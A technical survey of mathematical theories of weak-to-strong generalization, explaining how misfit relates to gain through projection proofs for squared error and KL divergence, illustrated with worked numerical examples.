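# Representation-based and misfit-based theories of weak-to-strong gains

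## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong machine-learning model trained only on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI named the phenomenon in 2023. They meant it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected later, when people would supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check. Researchers have since developed mathematical theories of the phenomenon. One family of explanations is based on the internal features that the strong model computes from its inputs, and on the part of the weak model's labels that the strong model fails to reproduce.

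Researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on true labels for some task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then record its predictions, including its mistakes, on inputs outside its training set. Next, they train a larger pretrained model, the student, using only those predictions as labels. For comparison, they also train a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This copy, the strong ceiling, indicates how well the student could have done with good supervision.

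In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure on models from the GPT-4 family. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language-classification tasks, plain fine-tuning typically closed about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, plain fine-tuning usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

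More elaborate methods can now do far better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of Claude agents search for training methods, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On a chat-preference dataset, the agents closed 97% of the gap, while the best of four earlier methods closed 23% after seven days of tuning by two of the researchers. The agents' methods filter or reweight the labels, or draw on judgements the strong model could already make. When the researchers applied one of these methods to a production model, the improvement was within the noise. Theories of representation and misfit mostly address the plain procedure, in which the student gets only the supervisor's labels.

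It is not obvious why the student should outperform its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. Training adjusts the student to reduce its disagreement with the supervisor, and a student that never disagreed would make all of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, naive training should end in perfect imitation and no improvement. So however closely the student fits its training labels, it can outperform the supervisor only if it disagrees with the supervisor on new inputs, mostly where the supervisor is wrong.

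### Representations and the measures of success

A pretrained network turns an input x into a vector of internal features h(x), called the representation of x, and a final step turns that vector into a prediction. A linear head is a final step that computes the prediction as w·h(x), where w is a vector of weights. Researchers can freeze h and train only w. In full fine-tuning, they update all of the model's weights, so h changes too.

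Most of the theory assumes a frozen representation, because fitting w is then a well-understood problem. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give three reasons for the assumption: practitioners often do train only a head; fine-tuning a large language model largely behaves like fitting a linear model to features derived from the network's gradients; and in their own experiments, their findings for linear heads carried over to fully fine-tuned language models. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, are more doubtful, noting that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from updating the features than from training only a linear head. A theory of frozen features may not capture that difference.

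Write f* for the true target, f_w for the supervisor's function and f_s for the student's, and let E stand for the average over fresh inputs. Under squared error, the two central quantities are

Gain = E[(f_w − f*)²] − E[(f_s − f*)²]

Misfit = E[(f_s − f_w)²]

The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, so a positive gain means that the student has a lower error than its supervisor. Computing the gain requires true labels, while computing the misfit requires only the two models' predictions on unlabelled inputs. Much of the interest in misfit comes from this difference, because if misfit tracked gain, one could estimate the improvement on tasks where nobody has the right answers.

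Experiments with language models more often report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

with each term a performance such as accuracy. It is 0 when the student merely matches the supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. PGR and gain can come apart. A student that goes from its supervisor's 70% to 75% has a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling is 80%, and 0.2 if the ceiling is 95%, though the improvement is five points either way.

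### Functions as points

Much of the theory is geometric and treats each function as a point. If a task has only two inputs, equally likely, a function's values on them are the coordinates of a point in the plane. More inputs add more coordinates, but the definitions below are the same. The squared distance between functions f and g is their mean squared difference, E[(f − g)²], and they are perpendicular when their product averages to zero. The supervisor's error is its squared distance from the target, and the misfit is the squared distance from student to supervisor.

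A class of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear heads on a frozen representation form a convex class, since the average of two weight vectors is another weight vector. Fully fine-tuned networks generally do not, because computing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) model the student as the projection of the supervisor onto the student's class. This projection is the member of the class with the smallest squared distance from the supervisor, and the student reaches it given unlimited data and complete training on squared error.

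For example, suppose the student in the two-input task can only give the same answer to both inputs, so its class is the diagonal line in the plane. Let the true labels be 5 and 5, and the supervisor's answers 8 and 4. The supervisor's error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. The student's best fit to those answers is their average, 6, which has an error of 1, so the gain is 4. The misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, equal to the gain. The supervisor's answers are off by +1 on both inputs, plus a further +2 on the first and −2 on the second. The student copies the shared error of +1 but can't copy the rest, because it must give both inputs the same answer.

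In this example the target lies in the student's class, an assumption called realizability. If the true labels are instead 9 and 3 and everything else stays the same, the supervisor's error drops to 1. The student still predicts 6 for both inputs, so its error is 9, and the misfit is still 4. The student has now discarded a real difference between the two labels. Charikar and colleagues proved that the gain is at least the misfit when the student's class is convex and contains the target, but in the altered example the target is outside the class.

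### Bias, variance and ridge regression

Pure projection assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the trained model depends on which examples were drawn. If training were repeated many times on new samples, the resulting predictors would scatter around their average. The squared distance from this average to the target is the squared bias, and the predictors' mean squared distance from the average is the variance. The expected error is the sum of the two. Bias is high when a model is too rigid for its task, and variance is high when a flexible model is trained on few and noisy labels.

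Linear regression picks the weights that minimize squared error on the training data, and ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. With plentiful data, the penalty multiplies the weight along each principal direction of the features by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the features in that direction. The weight barely changes when s is well above λ and nearly vanishes when s is well below it. A larger λ increases bias and reduces variance. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit as λ goes to zero. If the model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the ridgeless solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

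### Three ways of not copying an error

Some of the supervisor's error may lie outside what the student can represent, as the ±2 did in the two-input example. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) splits the error into a component within the student's class and a component perpendicular to it. A projection student inherits all of the first and filters out the second. Errors that the student can't represent are quite plausible with frozen features, because a large model's features need not encode a small model's confusions. They are less plausible when a large network is fully fine-tuned, because it can probably express most functions that a much smaller network computes.

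Alternatively, the student could represent the supervisor's error, but early stopping or a penalty prevents it from learning that error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes this for random-feature models, two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student is infinitely wide and the supervisor is narrow. After training for a time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each component of the supervisor's function, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features express that component. If the target lies in components with large ψ and the errors are spread over many with small ψ, stopping at the right time lets the student learn most of the target and little of the error. As training continues, the student's squared bias falls and its variance, which comes from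 the supervisor's random features, rises. If training is never stopped, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor and the gain vanishes.

A ridge penalty can have a similar effect. In Moniri and Hassani's model, both supervisor and student use ridge regression, and a student with a suitable penalty can beat a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but never one whose penalty was optimal or larger. Real models show signs of the same thing. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy on the chatbot-preference task rise and then start to fall well before one full pass through the data.

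The student may fit the supervisor's errors on its training inputs without repeating them on new ones. This is the least intuitive possibility, and statisticians call it benign overfitting. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the true label y is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor has only a noisy version of y, and at one noise level its error is 0.4. The student's representation has y itself in one coordinate and tiny random values in a very large number of others. The student can use these random coordinates to fit the difference between y and the supervisor's label on each training input, so its training error falls almost to zero. A new input's random coordinates are nearly perpendicular to those of every training input, so the memorized corrections barely affect the student's prediction.

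The student's test error in this example is about 0.16. The remaining error comes from the supervisor understating y, predicting 0.6y on average, which the student copies because its main coordinate can express it. The misfit is 0.24 on fresh inputs, the same as the gain, but close to zero on the training inputs, so measuring it on the training set would not reveal the effect.

Overfitting to weak labels can be benign or harmful. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a student network whose loss on the weak labels falls close to zero whether or not it generalizes. The student does well on new inputs if there are enough labelled examples and the signal is strong enough, relative to the noise and the dimension of the data. Below a threshold, it overfits harmfully. Wu and Sahai find a similarly sharp division in a classification model where the supervisor's labels are close to random guesses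 and the student either generalizes or ends up guessing too.

A student can outperform its supervisor even when it is not the stronger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show this for a supervisor and student with the same features and the same ridgeless training, run to convergence. The student matches the supervisor on every input it trained on, but those inputs are too few to determine the supervisor's whole function, so the student loses some of the information in it. Whether this loss helps depends on the number of labels and on whether the feature directions that drop out carry more noise than signal.

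In principle, an experiment could distinguish these explanations. If the student cannot represent the supervisor's error, the gain persists however many labels there are and however long the student trains. A gain from early stopping disappears with longer training, regardless of the number of labels. A gain from benign overfitting persists with longer training but should shrink once there are enough labels to determine the supervisor's function on new inputs as well. Burns and colleagues' remark about perfect imitation therefore applies only to a student that can represent its supervisor and trains long enough to do so. In a large language model, all three mechanisms may operate at once.

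### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs are most useful for showing what is possible and what is necessary. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect arises in simple networks without pretraining, purely because the student is larger, so it does not require a pretrained learner like GPT-4. Their result does not establish whether size explains the effect in GPT-4, which may be due mostly to pretraining. A theorem also applies only where its assumptions hold. Charikar and colleagues' result covers squared error and convex classes but not classification, and Li and Cai note that their linear theory does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning.

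Controlled experiments make some of the theorem's assumptions true by construction and test the rest. Charikar and colleagues froze the representations, trained only linear heads, and measured gain and misfit on fresh samples. In one version they gave the student the same representation that generated the target, which guarantees realizability, and in others they gave it an imperfect one. Comparing the versions shows how much harm it does to violate a particular assumption, which is hard to learn from a commercial language model.

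Tests on whole models show whether a quantity from the theory predicts gains in practice, but causes are harder to isolate at this scale. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* pairs four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks, and tests whether the similarity of two models before training predicts the student's improvement. The experiment used a confidence-weighted training objective, so some of the improvement may come from the objective and not from the models' differences. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an entire 7-billion-parameter model in one of their three setups. Their theory requires a fixed representation, but fine-tuning the whole model changes its representation, so they used activations recorded before fine-tuning instead. A correlation that holds despite this substitution is good evidence that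 the measure is useful, but weaker evidence that the mechanism behind the correlation is the one in the proof.

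## A geometric proof that the gain is at least the misfit

Charikar and colleagues prove their result for regression, where models predict a number and the error is squared. The supervisor is f_w∘h_w, a function f_w applied to a representation h_w. The target is f*∘h*, where h* is an ideal representation that makes the task easy. The student's representation h_s is frozen, and training chooses a function to apply to it from a class F_s, usually the set of linear heads.

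In this picture, a strong model is strong because its representation is good. The paper compares it to a person who speaks Spanish and French and starts to learn Italian. That person can draw on features of both languages that someone who speaks only English doesn't know.

The theorem requires F_s to be convex, the target to be realizable, and the student to be the exact projection of the supervisor onto the student's class. The supervisor can be any function, however well or badly trained.

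Write W for the supervisor f_w∘h_w, T for the target f*∘h* and S for the trained student, and let d(F, G) = E[(F − G)²] be the squared distance between two functions. Theorem 1 is then

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W)

In other words, the gain is at least the misfit.

The proof requires that a closest member of the class exist. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, note that it exists and is unique if the convex class is also closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences. They also show that a student very close to the minimum satisfies the inequality up to a small error, and extend the result to other losses.

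### The proof

Let V be the set of all functions the student could learn, which are the functions f∘h_s with f in F_s. V is convex because F_s is convex and the average of f∘h_s and g∘h_s is the average of f and g applied to the same features h_s. This step depends on the frozen representation and generally fails under full fine-tuning.

The proof then expands a square. Write W's distance to the target as a trip through S, using T − W = (T − S) + (S − W):

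d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2K, where K = E[(T − S)(S − W)]

This holds for any three functions, with no assumptions. Moving d(S, T) to the other side gives

Gain = Misfit + 2K

So the theorem is true exactly when the cross term K is zero or positive, and the rest of the proof establishes its sign.

Take a small step from the student towards the target, to the function M = S + t(T − S), with t between 0 and 1. M is a weighted average of S and T. Both belong to V, the target by realizability, so M belongs to V by convexity. Since S is the closest member of V to the supervisor, M can't be any closer:

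d(M, W) ≥ d(S, W)

Expanding the left side in the same way as before gives

d(S, W) + 2tK + t²d(S, T) ≥ d(S, W)

Subtracting d(S, W) from both sides and dividing by t leaves 2K + t·d(S, T) ≥ 0. As t goes to 0, the second term vanishes, so K ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

The step has to be small. A full step to the target, with t = 1, would give only 2K + d(S, T) ≥ 0, which means that the supervisor's error is at least the misfit. That inequality would still allow the student to be worse than its supervisor.

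Geometrically, K ≥ 0 means that the triangle formed by supervisor, student and target has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving towards the target, so it would not be the closest member of the class. A better-known fact is that projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it farther from any member of the set. Hazan's (2019) textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, calls this the Pythagorean theorem. This fact alone guarantees only that the student is no worse than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues keep the misfit term, which gives a minimum for how much better the student must be.

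### Four small examples

Let u and v be two functions of the input, each with an average square of 1, whose product averages to zero. For example, they could be the results, +1 or −1, of two independent coin flips. The squared distance between au + bv and cu + dv is (a − c)² + (b − d)², so readers can check the example by hand.

| Student class | Target | Supervisor | Trained student | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
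|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·u, any a | 3u | 2u + 2v | 2u | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| a·u, 0 ≤ a ≤ 3 | 2u | 4u + 2v | 3u | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0 or 10u only | 10u | 4u | 0 | 36 | 100 | 16 | −64 |
| a·u, any a | 3u + 2v | 3u + 2v | 3u | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

In the top row, the student's representation contains u but not v. The supervisor makes two mistakes: its coefficient on u is too small by 1, and it adds 2v, which is unrelated to the target. The student copies the first mistake but cannot copy the second. Gain and misfit are both 4. They are equal because the student's class is a whole line, so the small step in the proof can also go away from the target, which shows that K ≤ 0 as well as K ≥ 0. Li and Cai state more generally that the gain equals the misfit whenever the student's class is a linear space that contains the target. Ordinary linear heads form a linear space.

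The student in the next row has a limit on its coefficient, as it might if someone restricted the size of its weights. The supervisor's coefficient on u is 4, the target's is 2, and the student stops at the limit of 3. Moving the coefficient from 4 to 3 adds 1 to the misfit, but it reduces the squared error on u from 4 to 1, which adds 3 to the gain. The extra 2 is the cross term, since K = 1 here. The limit helps because it correctly rules out target coefficients above 3. For a class with edges like this one, the misfit is only a lower bound on the gain.

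The third row shows why convexity matters. The student can output only 0 or 10u. The target, 10u, is in the class, so realizability holds. But the supervisor's 4u is closer to 0 than to 10u (squared distance 16 versus 36), so training selects 0, and the student is far worse than its supervisor. The proof fails at the small step, because functions such as u or 2u are not in the class. If the class contained every a·u from 0 to 10, the student would copy 4u exactly and the gain would be zero.

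A gap in the class is not always harmful. With a supervisor of 6u, the same two-option student would choose 10u and make no errors. Without convexity, the outcome depends on which side of the gap the supervisor is closer to. Charikar and colleagues found that gain still tracked misfit in synthetic experiments where a nonlinear function after the linear head made the class non-convex.

In the bottom row, the supervisor is perfect, and the student's representation lacks part of the target. As in the top row, the student drops 2v and the misfit is 4. But this time 2v was correct, so the student does worse than the supervisor by exactly the misfit. Charikar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they had their stronger model supervise the weaker one.

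Li and Cai give a formula that covers both of the rows with an unrestricted line. For a student class that is a linear space, split the supervisor's error and the target into the parts inside and outside that space. Then

Gain = (squared size of the error outside) − (squared size of the target outside)

This is 4 − 0 in the top row and 0 − 4 in the bottom row. Realizability makes the second term zero.

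### Imperfect representations and finite samples

No real representation contains the target exactly, and no student sees unlimited labels. Theorem 2 allows for both. Let S* be the member of the student's class closest to the target, which is the strong ceiling under ideal training, and let ε = d(S*, T) be its error. Let Ŝ be the student that minimizes the average squared difference from the supervisor on n randomly drawn inputs. If all the functions involved are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

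d(Ŝ, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(Ŝ, W) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

where C is a constant that measures the complexity of F_s. The notation O(·) hides constant factors, so the theorem describes how the error terms shrink and does not give their size in any particular case.

The √ε term comes from replacing the target with S*. Since S* is in the class, Theorem 1 applies to it without any change:

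d(S, S*) ≤ d(W, S*) − d(S, W)

The distances that matter are those to T, however, and squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality. Their square roots do, so √d(S, T) ≤ √d(S, S*) + √ε. Squaring both sides gives

d(S, T) ≤ d(S, S*) + ε + 2√(ε·d(S, S*))

When ε is small, √ε is much larger than ε, so the last term dominates. The same conversion on the supervisor's side adds another term of this kind.

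Even a very good representation can therefore leave a noticeable gap between misfit and gain. Suppose the student can be any multiple of u, the target is 3u + 0.1v and the supervisor is 3u + 2.1v. The ceiling's error ε is only 0.01. The student learns 3u, so the gain is 4 − 0.01 = 3.99, but the misfit is 2.1² = 4.41. The misfit exceeds the gain by 0.42, or 42ε. With a supervisor of 3u − 1.9v, which has the same error of 4, the gain would still be 3.99 but the misfit would be only 3.61. The sign of the difference depends on whether the supervisor's error points the same way as the part of the target that the student can't represent.

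The n^(−1/4) terms come from a bound on the distance between the trained student Ŝ and the ideal projection S. For a bounded class, the average squared difference on the sample is within about n^(−1/2) of its true value for every function in the class at once. Ŝ does at least as well as S on the sample, so its true misfit can exceed that of S by at most about n^(−1/2). The inequality from Theorem 1 also implies that d(Ŝ, W) is at least d(S, W) + d(Ŝ, S). The squared distance d(Ŝ, S) is therefore at most about n^(−1/2), and its square root is at most about n^(−1/4).

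The proof then carries this over to the student's error on the true task by using the triangle inequality again, which produces a term 2√(d(S, T)·d(Ŝ, S)). The square root turns n^(−1/2) into the slow rate n^(−1/4). With 10,000 labels, n^(−1/4) is still 0.1, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

The rate is probably pessimistic for linear heads. According to *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), the n^(−1/2) rate comes from a crude bound that treats the variance of the loss difference between the trained function and the best one as constant. If this variance shrinks in proportion to the difference, a property called the Bernstein condition, the rate can improve to n^(−1) for sufficiently simple classes. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) shows that strongly convex losses, such as squared error, satisfy the condition when the class is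 convex. Using the faster rate in Charikar and colleagues' argument would give a final error term of about n^(−1/2), so four times as many labels would halve it.

### When a large misfit is good news

Charikar and colleagues interpret misfit as the "erroneous knowledge" that the student does not obtain from its supervisor. Their assumptions justify this reading, because if the class is a linear space containing the target, any part of the supervisor's function outside the class can't be part of the target and must be error. They remark that, under realizability, projection only moves the supervisor's function towards the truth. Without realizability, the discarded part may be error, correct information or a mixture of the two.

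Misfit is also a poor indicator of gain if training has gone wrong. Suppose faulty optimization left the student in the top row of the table at −u instead of 2u. Its misfit would rise from 4 to 13, and its error from 1 to 16. The theorem applies to the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the supervisor as well as it can, so it doesn't guarantee any gain from deliberately pushing the two models apart.

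If the theorem's assumptions hold, the misfit can't exceed the supervisor's error, because the student's error can't be negative. This gives a way to check the assumptions. In the bottom row of the table, the misfit is 4 and the supervisor's error is 0, so an assumption has failed. Charikar and colleagues found several such cases on two datasets of molecular properties and concluded that the error terms of Theorem 2 were not negligible there. The check can miss failures, though. The two-option student has a misfit of 16, well below its supervisor's error of 36, but still does much worse than its supervisor. The check also needs true labels to measure the supervisor's error. Whether the gain can be determined from unlabelled data alone is a separate problem.

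A larger misfit does not mean a better student, even when every assumption holds. Changing the supervisor in the top row from 2u + 2v to 2u + 10v raises both the misfit and the gain from 4 to 100, but the student is still 2u, with an error of 1. The gain is larger only because the supervisor is worse. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for supervisors that produce large misfits, arguing that these best draw out the strong model's existing knowledge. This example is a reason to be cautious about that suggestion. They also propose a quantity better suited to choosing among students trained by different supervisors, the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the theorem's upper bound on the student's error. It equals 1 for both of these supervisors.

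### A student that can copy its supervisor

If the student's class contains the supervisor's function, the projection is that same function, so misfit and gain are both zero. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the student is no worse than the supervisor.

A larger model's richer representation makes realizability more plausible, but enlarging the class can only reduce the misfit, since there are more functions to choose from. Suppose the student in the top row acquires v as a second feature. It can now represent the supervisor's 2u + 2v and copies it, so its error rises from 1 to 5. The extra feature brings no benefit in return, because the class already contained the target, 3u.

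*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier misfit theories for not explaining why a larger student is usually needed to see the effect. In the setting of Theorem 1, the best student has features that cover the task and leave out the supervisor's mistakes. A larger model might have such features because of better pretraining, but the theorem does not connect them to model size.

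A student that can copy its supervisor can still gain, but the gain has to come from something Theorem 1 leaves out, such as early stopping, a penalty on the weights or a shortage of labels. For instance, the student that Zeinalpour and Najafi study gains only because its labels are scarce, and with unlimited labels it would become a copy of its supervisor.

### What is missing about the supervisor

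The proof doesn't use the supervisor's representation h_w. The representation affects the result only through the finished function W, which Charikar and colleagues allow to be any function. This makes the theorem very general, but also unable to predict which supervisor will suit a given student.

If the target is 3u and the student can be any multiple of u, the supervisors 2u + 2v and 5u + v both have an error of 5. The student trained by the first has an error of 1, and the student trained by the second has an error of 4, because more of the second supervisor's error lies along u, the feature it shares with the student. Under the theorem's assumptions, one can see this difference from the misfits of 4 and 1, but only after training both students. Explaining it in advance would require an account of how h_w shapes the supervisor's errors and how those errors line up with h_s.

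Xue and colleagues also criticize the analysis for assuming a good strong representation and not describing what the weak one contributes. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) model both representations. They find that when noise in the supervisor's own training labels causes it to make errors, the student inherits those errors in the feature directions the two models share. In the supervisor's other directions, the errors act on the student like independent label noise, which averages out as the number of weak labels grows.

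## Proofs for cross-entropy and for student classes that are not convex

Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers squared error, but developers usually train language models to choose among classes, with cross-entropy as the loss. A classifier gives each class a probability, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct class. With two classes, let T(x) be the true probability of the first class and F(x) a model's estimate of it. Then

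CE(T, F) = KL(T‖F) + H(T)

where KL(T‖F) is the average over inputs of T log(T/F) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − F)), and H(T) is the entropy of the target, a measure of how uncertain the true labels are. H(T) is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's. A bound on the gain in KL is therefore also a bound on the gain in cross-entropy.

KL belongs to the Bregman divergences, a family of measures that keep enough of the geometry of squared distance for the projection proof to work. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used this to extend the result to classification. Unlike squared distance, KL is not symmetric. For example, with natural logarithms, KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37 and KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51.

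### A Pythagorean inequality for KL

Take a smooth, strictly convex function ψ. Its Bregman divergence is

D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ψ′(q)(p − q)

This is the height of ψ at p above its tangent line at q. It is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Choosing ψ(p) = p² gives the squared difference. Choosing ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives KL, and ψ′(q) is then log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q.

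As before, let W be the supervisor, T the target and S the trained student, and let D(F, G) now stand for the average divergence over inputs. Multiplying out the definition gives, for any three functions,

D(T, W) = D(T, S) + D(S, W) + K, where K = E[(T − S)(ψ′(S) − ψ′(W))]

So the gain is the misfit D(S, W) plus K, and again it is at least the misfit if K ≥ 0. Suppose training has found the member S of a convex class that minimizes D(S, W), and T is also in the class. If the student takes a small step from S towards T, its divergence from the supervisor changes at rate K. That rate can't be negative, because S already minimizes the divergence over the class. Hence K ≥ 0, which is the Pythagorean inequality for Bregman divergences.

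Mulgund and Pabbaraju's Theorem 4.1 states the result for any Bregman divergence. Besides realizability and convexity, it requires that a divergence that shrinks to zero must force its two arguments together, which KL does. For cross-entropy, the inequality is

CE(T, S) ≤ CE(T, W) − KL(S‖W)

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proved the same inequality using the small-step argument. It also allows for a finite sample of n labels and a target outside the class. The extra terms are of order √ε, where ε is the strong ceiling's error, and n^(−1/2), which shrinks faster than the n^(−1/4) in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

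The inequality concerns loss and does not guarantee higher accuracy. For example, on ten inputs that each have one correct class, a supervisor that always gives that class a probability of 0.51 has an accuracy of 100% and a cross-entropy of 0.67. A student that gives it 0.99 on nine inputs and 0.4 on the tenth has a cross-entropy of 0.10, but its accuracy is 90%. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect the two measures to improve together in practice, but say that their theory does not establish this.

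### Why the student has to come first

The misfit in the theorem is KL(S‖W), with the student in the first argument. Ordinary training on a supervisor's probabilities minimizes KL(W‖S), known as forward KL. The proof needs the reverse direction because K then plays two roles: it is the leftover term in the three-function identity and also the rate of change that training has made non-negative. With forward KL, training guarantees something else:

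E[(W − S)(T − S)/(S(1 − S))] ≤ 0

This expression does not appear in the identity, so its sign does not determine the sign of the leftover term. Yao and colleagues encountered the same problem and concluded that a forward-KL version of their proof may need an additional assumption.

For example, suppose two inputs are equally likely and the student has to give both the same probability. The true probability is 0.9 on both. The supervisor outputs 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, so its error is (0 + 0.368)/2 = 0.184.

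| Training loss | Student's output | Student error | Gain | Misfit in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| Reverse KL | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The student learns the ordinary average of the supervisor's outputs under forward KL and the average of their log-odds under reverse KL. The supervisor's odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so averaging the log-odds gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The gain equals the misfit under reverse KL. The student still improves on its supervisor under forward KL, but by less than the misfit, so the theorem's inequality fails.

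Averaging log-odds gives more weight to confident answers. Yao and colleagues chose reverse KL for a similar reason. They expected a student trained this way to concentrate on what the supervisor is sure of and pay less attention to the rest, where weak labels are often noise. In the example, the confident answer was correct. If the true probability were 0.6 on both inputs, the forward student would have the lower error, 0.023 against the reverse student's 0.054, even though the reverse student's gain would still equal its misfit of 0.112. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain under reverse KL, but it doesn't show that reverse KL produces the better student. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

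Forward KL has a guarantee too, though a weaker one. Under the same two assumptions, a convex class and a realizable target, the condition that training imposes can be rearranged into

E[T·W/S + (1 − T)(1 − W)/(1 − S)] ≤ 1

If labels are drawn from the true probabilities, the left side is the average ratio of the supervisor's probability for the label to the student's. The gain is minus the average logarithm of this ratio. Because the logarithm is concave, an average ratio of at most 1 means that the average logarithm is at most 0, so the gain can't be negative. Under the assumptions of Yao and colleagues, the distinctive advantage of reverse KL is that it makes the misfit a lower bound on the gain. This is narrower than the advantage they present, which is that the student beats the supervisor.

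### Logistic heads are not a convex class

Yao and colleagues treat linear heads as a convex class in classification, as they are in regression, and say their theorem covers fine-tuning of the last linear layer. But a classifier converts the linear output to a probability, usually with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) when there are two classes, and the resulting class of functions is not convex.

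Suppose the representation is a single number x and the student's class consists of σ(wx) for every weight w. This class is not convex. It contains σ(10x) and, with w = 0, the constant 1/2, and the average of these two rises from 1/4 for very negative x to 3/4 for very positive x. No function in the class does this, because σ(wx) ranges from 0 to 1 unless w is zero, when it is constant, and the same is true if the head has a bias term.

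Logistic heads are convex in a different sense, since averaging two heads' log-odds gives the log-odds of another head. This leads to a guarantee for ordinary training, with the error measured the other way round. When a logistic head has converged on forward KL, its disagreement with the supervisor, W − S, averages to zero against every feature. If the target is also a logistic head on these features, the log-odds of S and T differ by a linear function of the features, so the leftover term in the corresponding identity vanishes:

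KL(W‖T) − KL(S‖T) = KL(W‖S)

Here the gain equals the forward misfit exactly. But the target is the second argument of the KL divergence, so this is not the gain in cross-entropy on true labels. If the true labels are certain, KL(S‖T) is infinite for any student that gives some probability to a wrong label. The equation is therefore informative only for tasks where the true answer is probabilistic.

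Mulgund and Pabbaraju keep the usual error measure and change the student. They train k logistic heads on the same representation, together with non-negative mixing weights that sum to 1, and the student outputs the weighted average of the heads' probabilities. If k could be as large as necessary, these mixtures would form a convex class. If the number of possible inputs is finite, one more head than inputs would be enough, but that is far too many in practice. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that fixing k adds only an error term of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c classes, regardless of the number of inputs. The student must still minimize reverse KL, and the target must still be realizable. The heads' probabilities must also not get too close to 0, which a penalty on the heads' weights can ensure.

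The proof uses random sampling. A mixture of any number of heads defines a probability distribution over heads. Averaging k heads drawn from that distribution gives nearly the same function as the mixture, and the expected increase in divergence from the supervisor is of order 1/k. But the theorem is about the student's error on the true task, and converting a small divergence between two students into a small difference in their errors requires a square root, which turns 1/k into 1/√k.

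The constants in the proof's error terms are large. With two classes and k = 100 heads whose probabilities can fall to 0.1, the terms add up to about 2.3, while guessing 1/2 every time gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Reducing the total to about 0.1 would take around 50,000 heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments with 100 heads came much closer to the inequality than the proof guarantees, and they suspect that the proof can be tightened.

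The extra heads have two other drawbacks. First, the theorem applies only to students near the minimum of the reverse-KL objective, which is not convex in the weights, so training may not find it. With ordinary cross-entropy and a single logistic head, the objective is convex and training reliably finds the minimum. Second, a mixture can copy more supervisors than a single head can. If the target is σ(10x) and the supervisor is the average of σ(10x) and 1/2, a student with two heads can reproduce the supervisor perfectly, and its gain is zero.

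### Bounds that hold for any student

Without convexity or realizability, one can still limit how far the student's error is from the supervisor's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that for any two models whose probabilities never fall below some γ > 0,

|KL(T‖S) − KL(T‖W)| ≤ C·√KL(W‖S)

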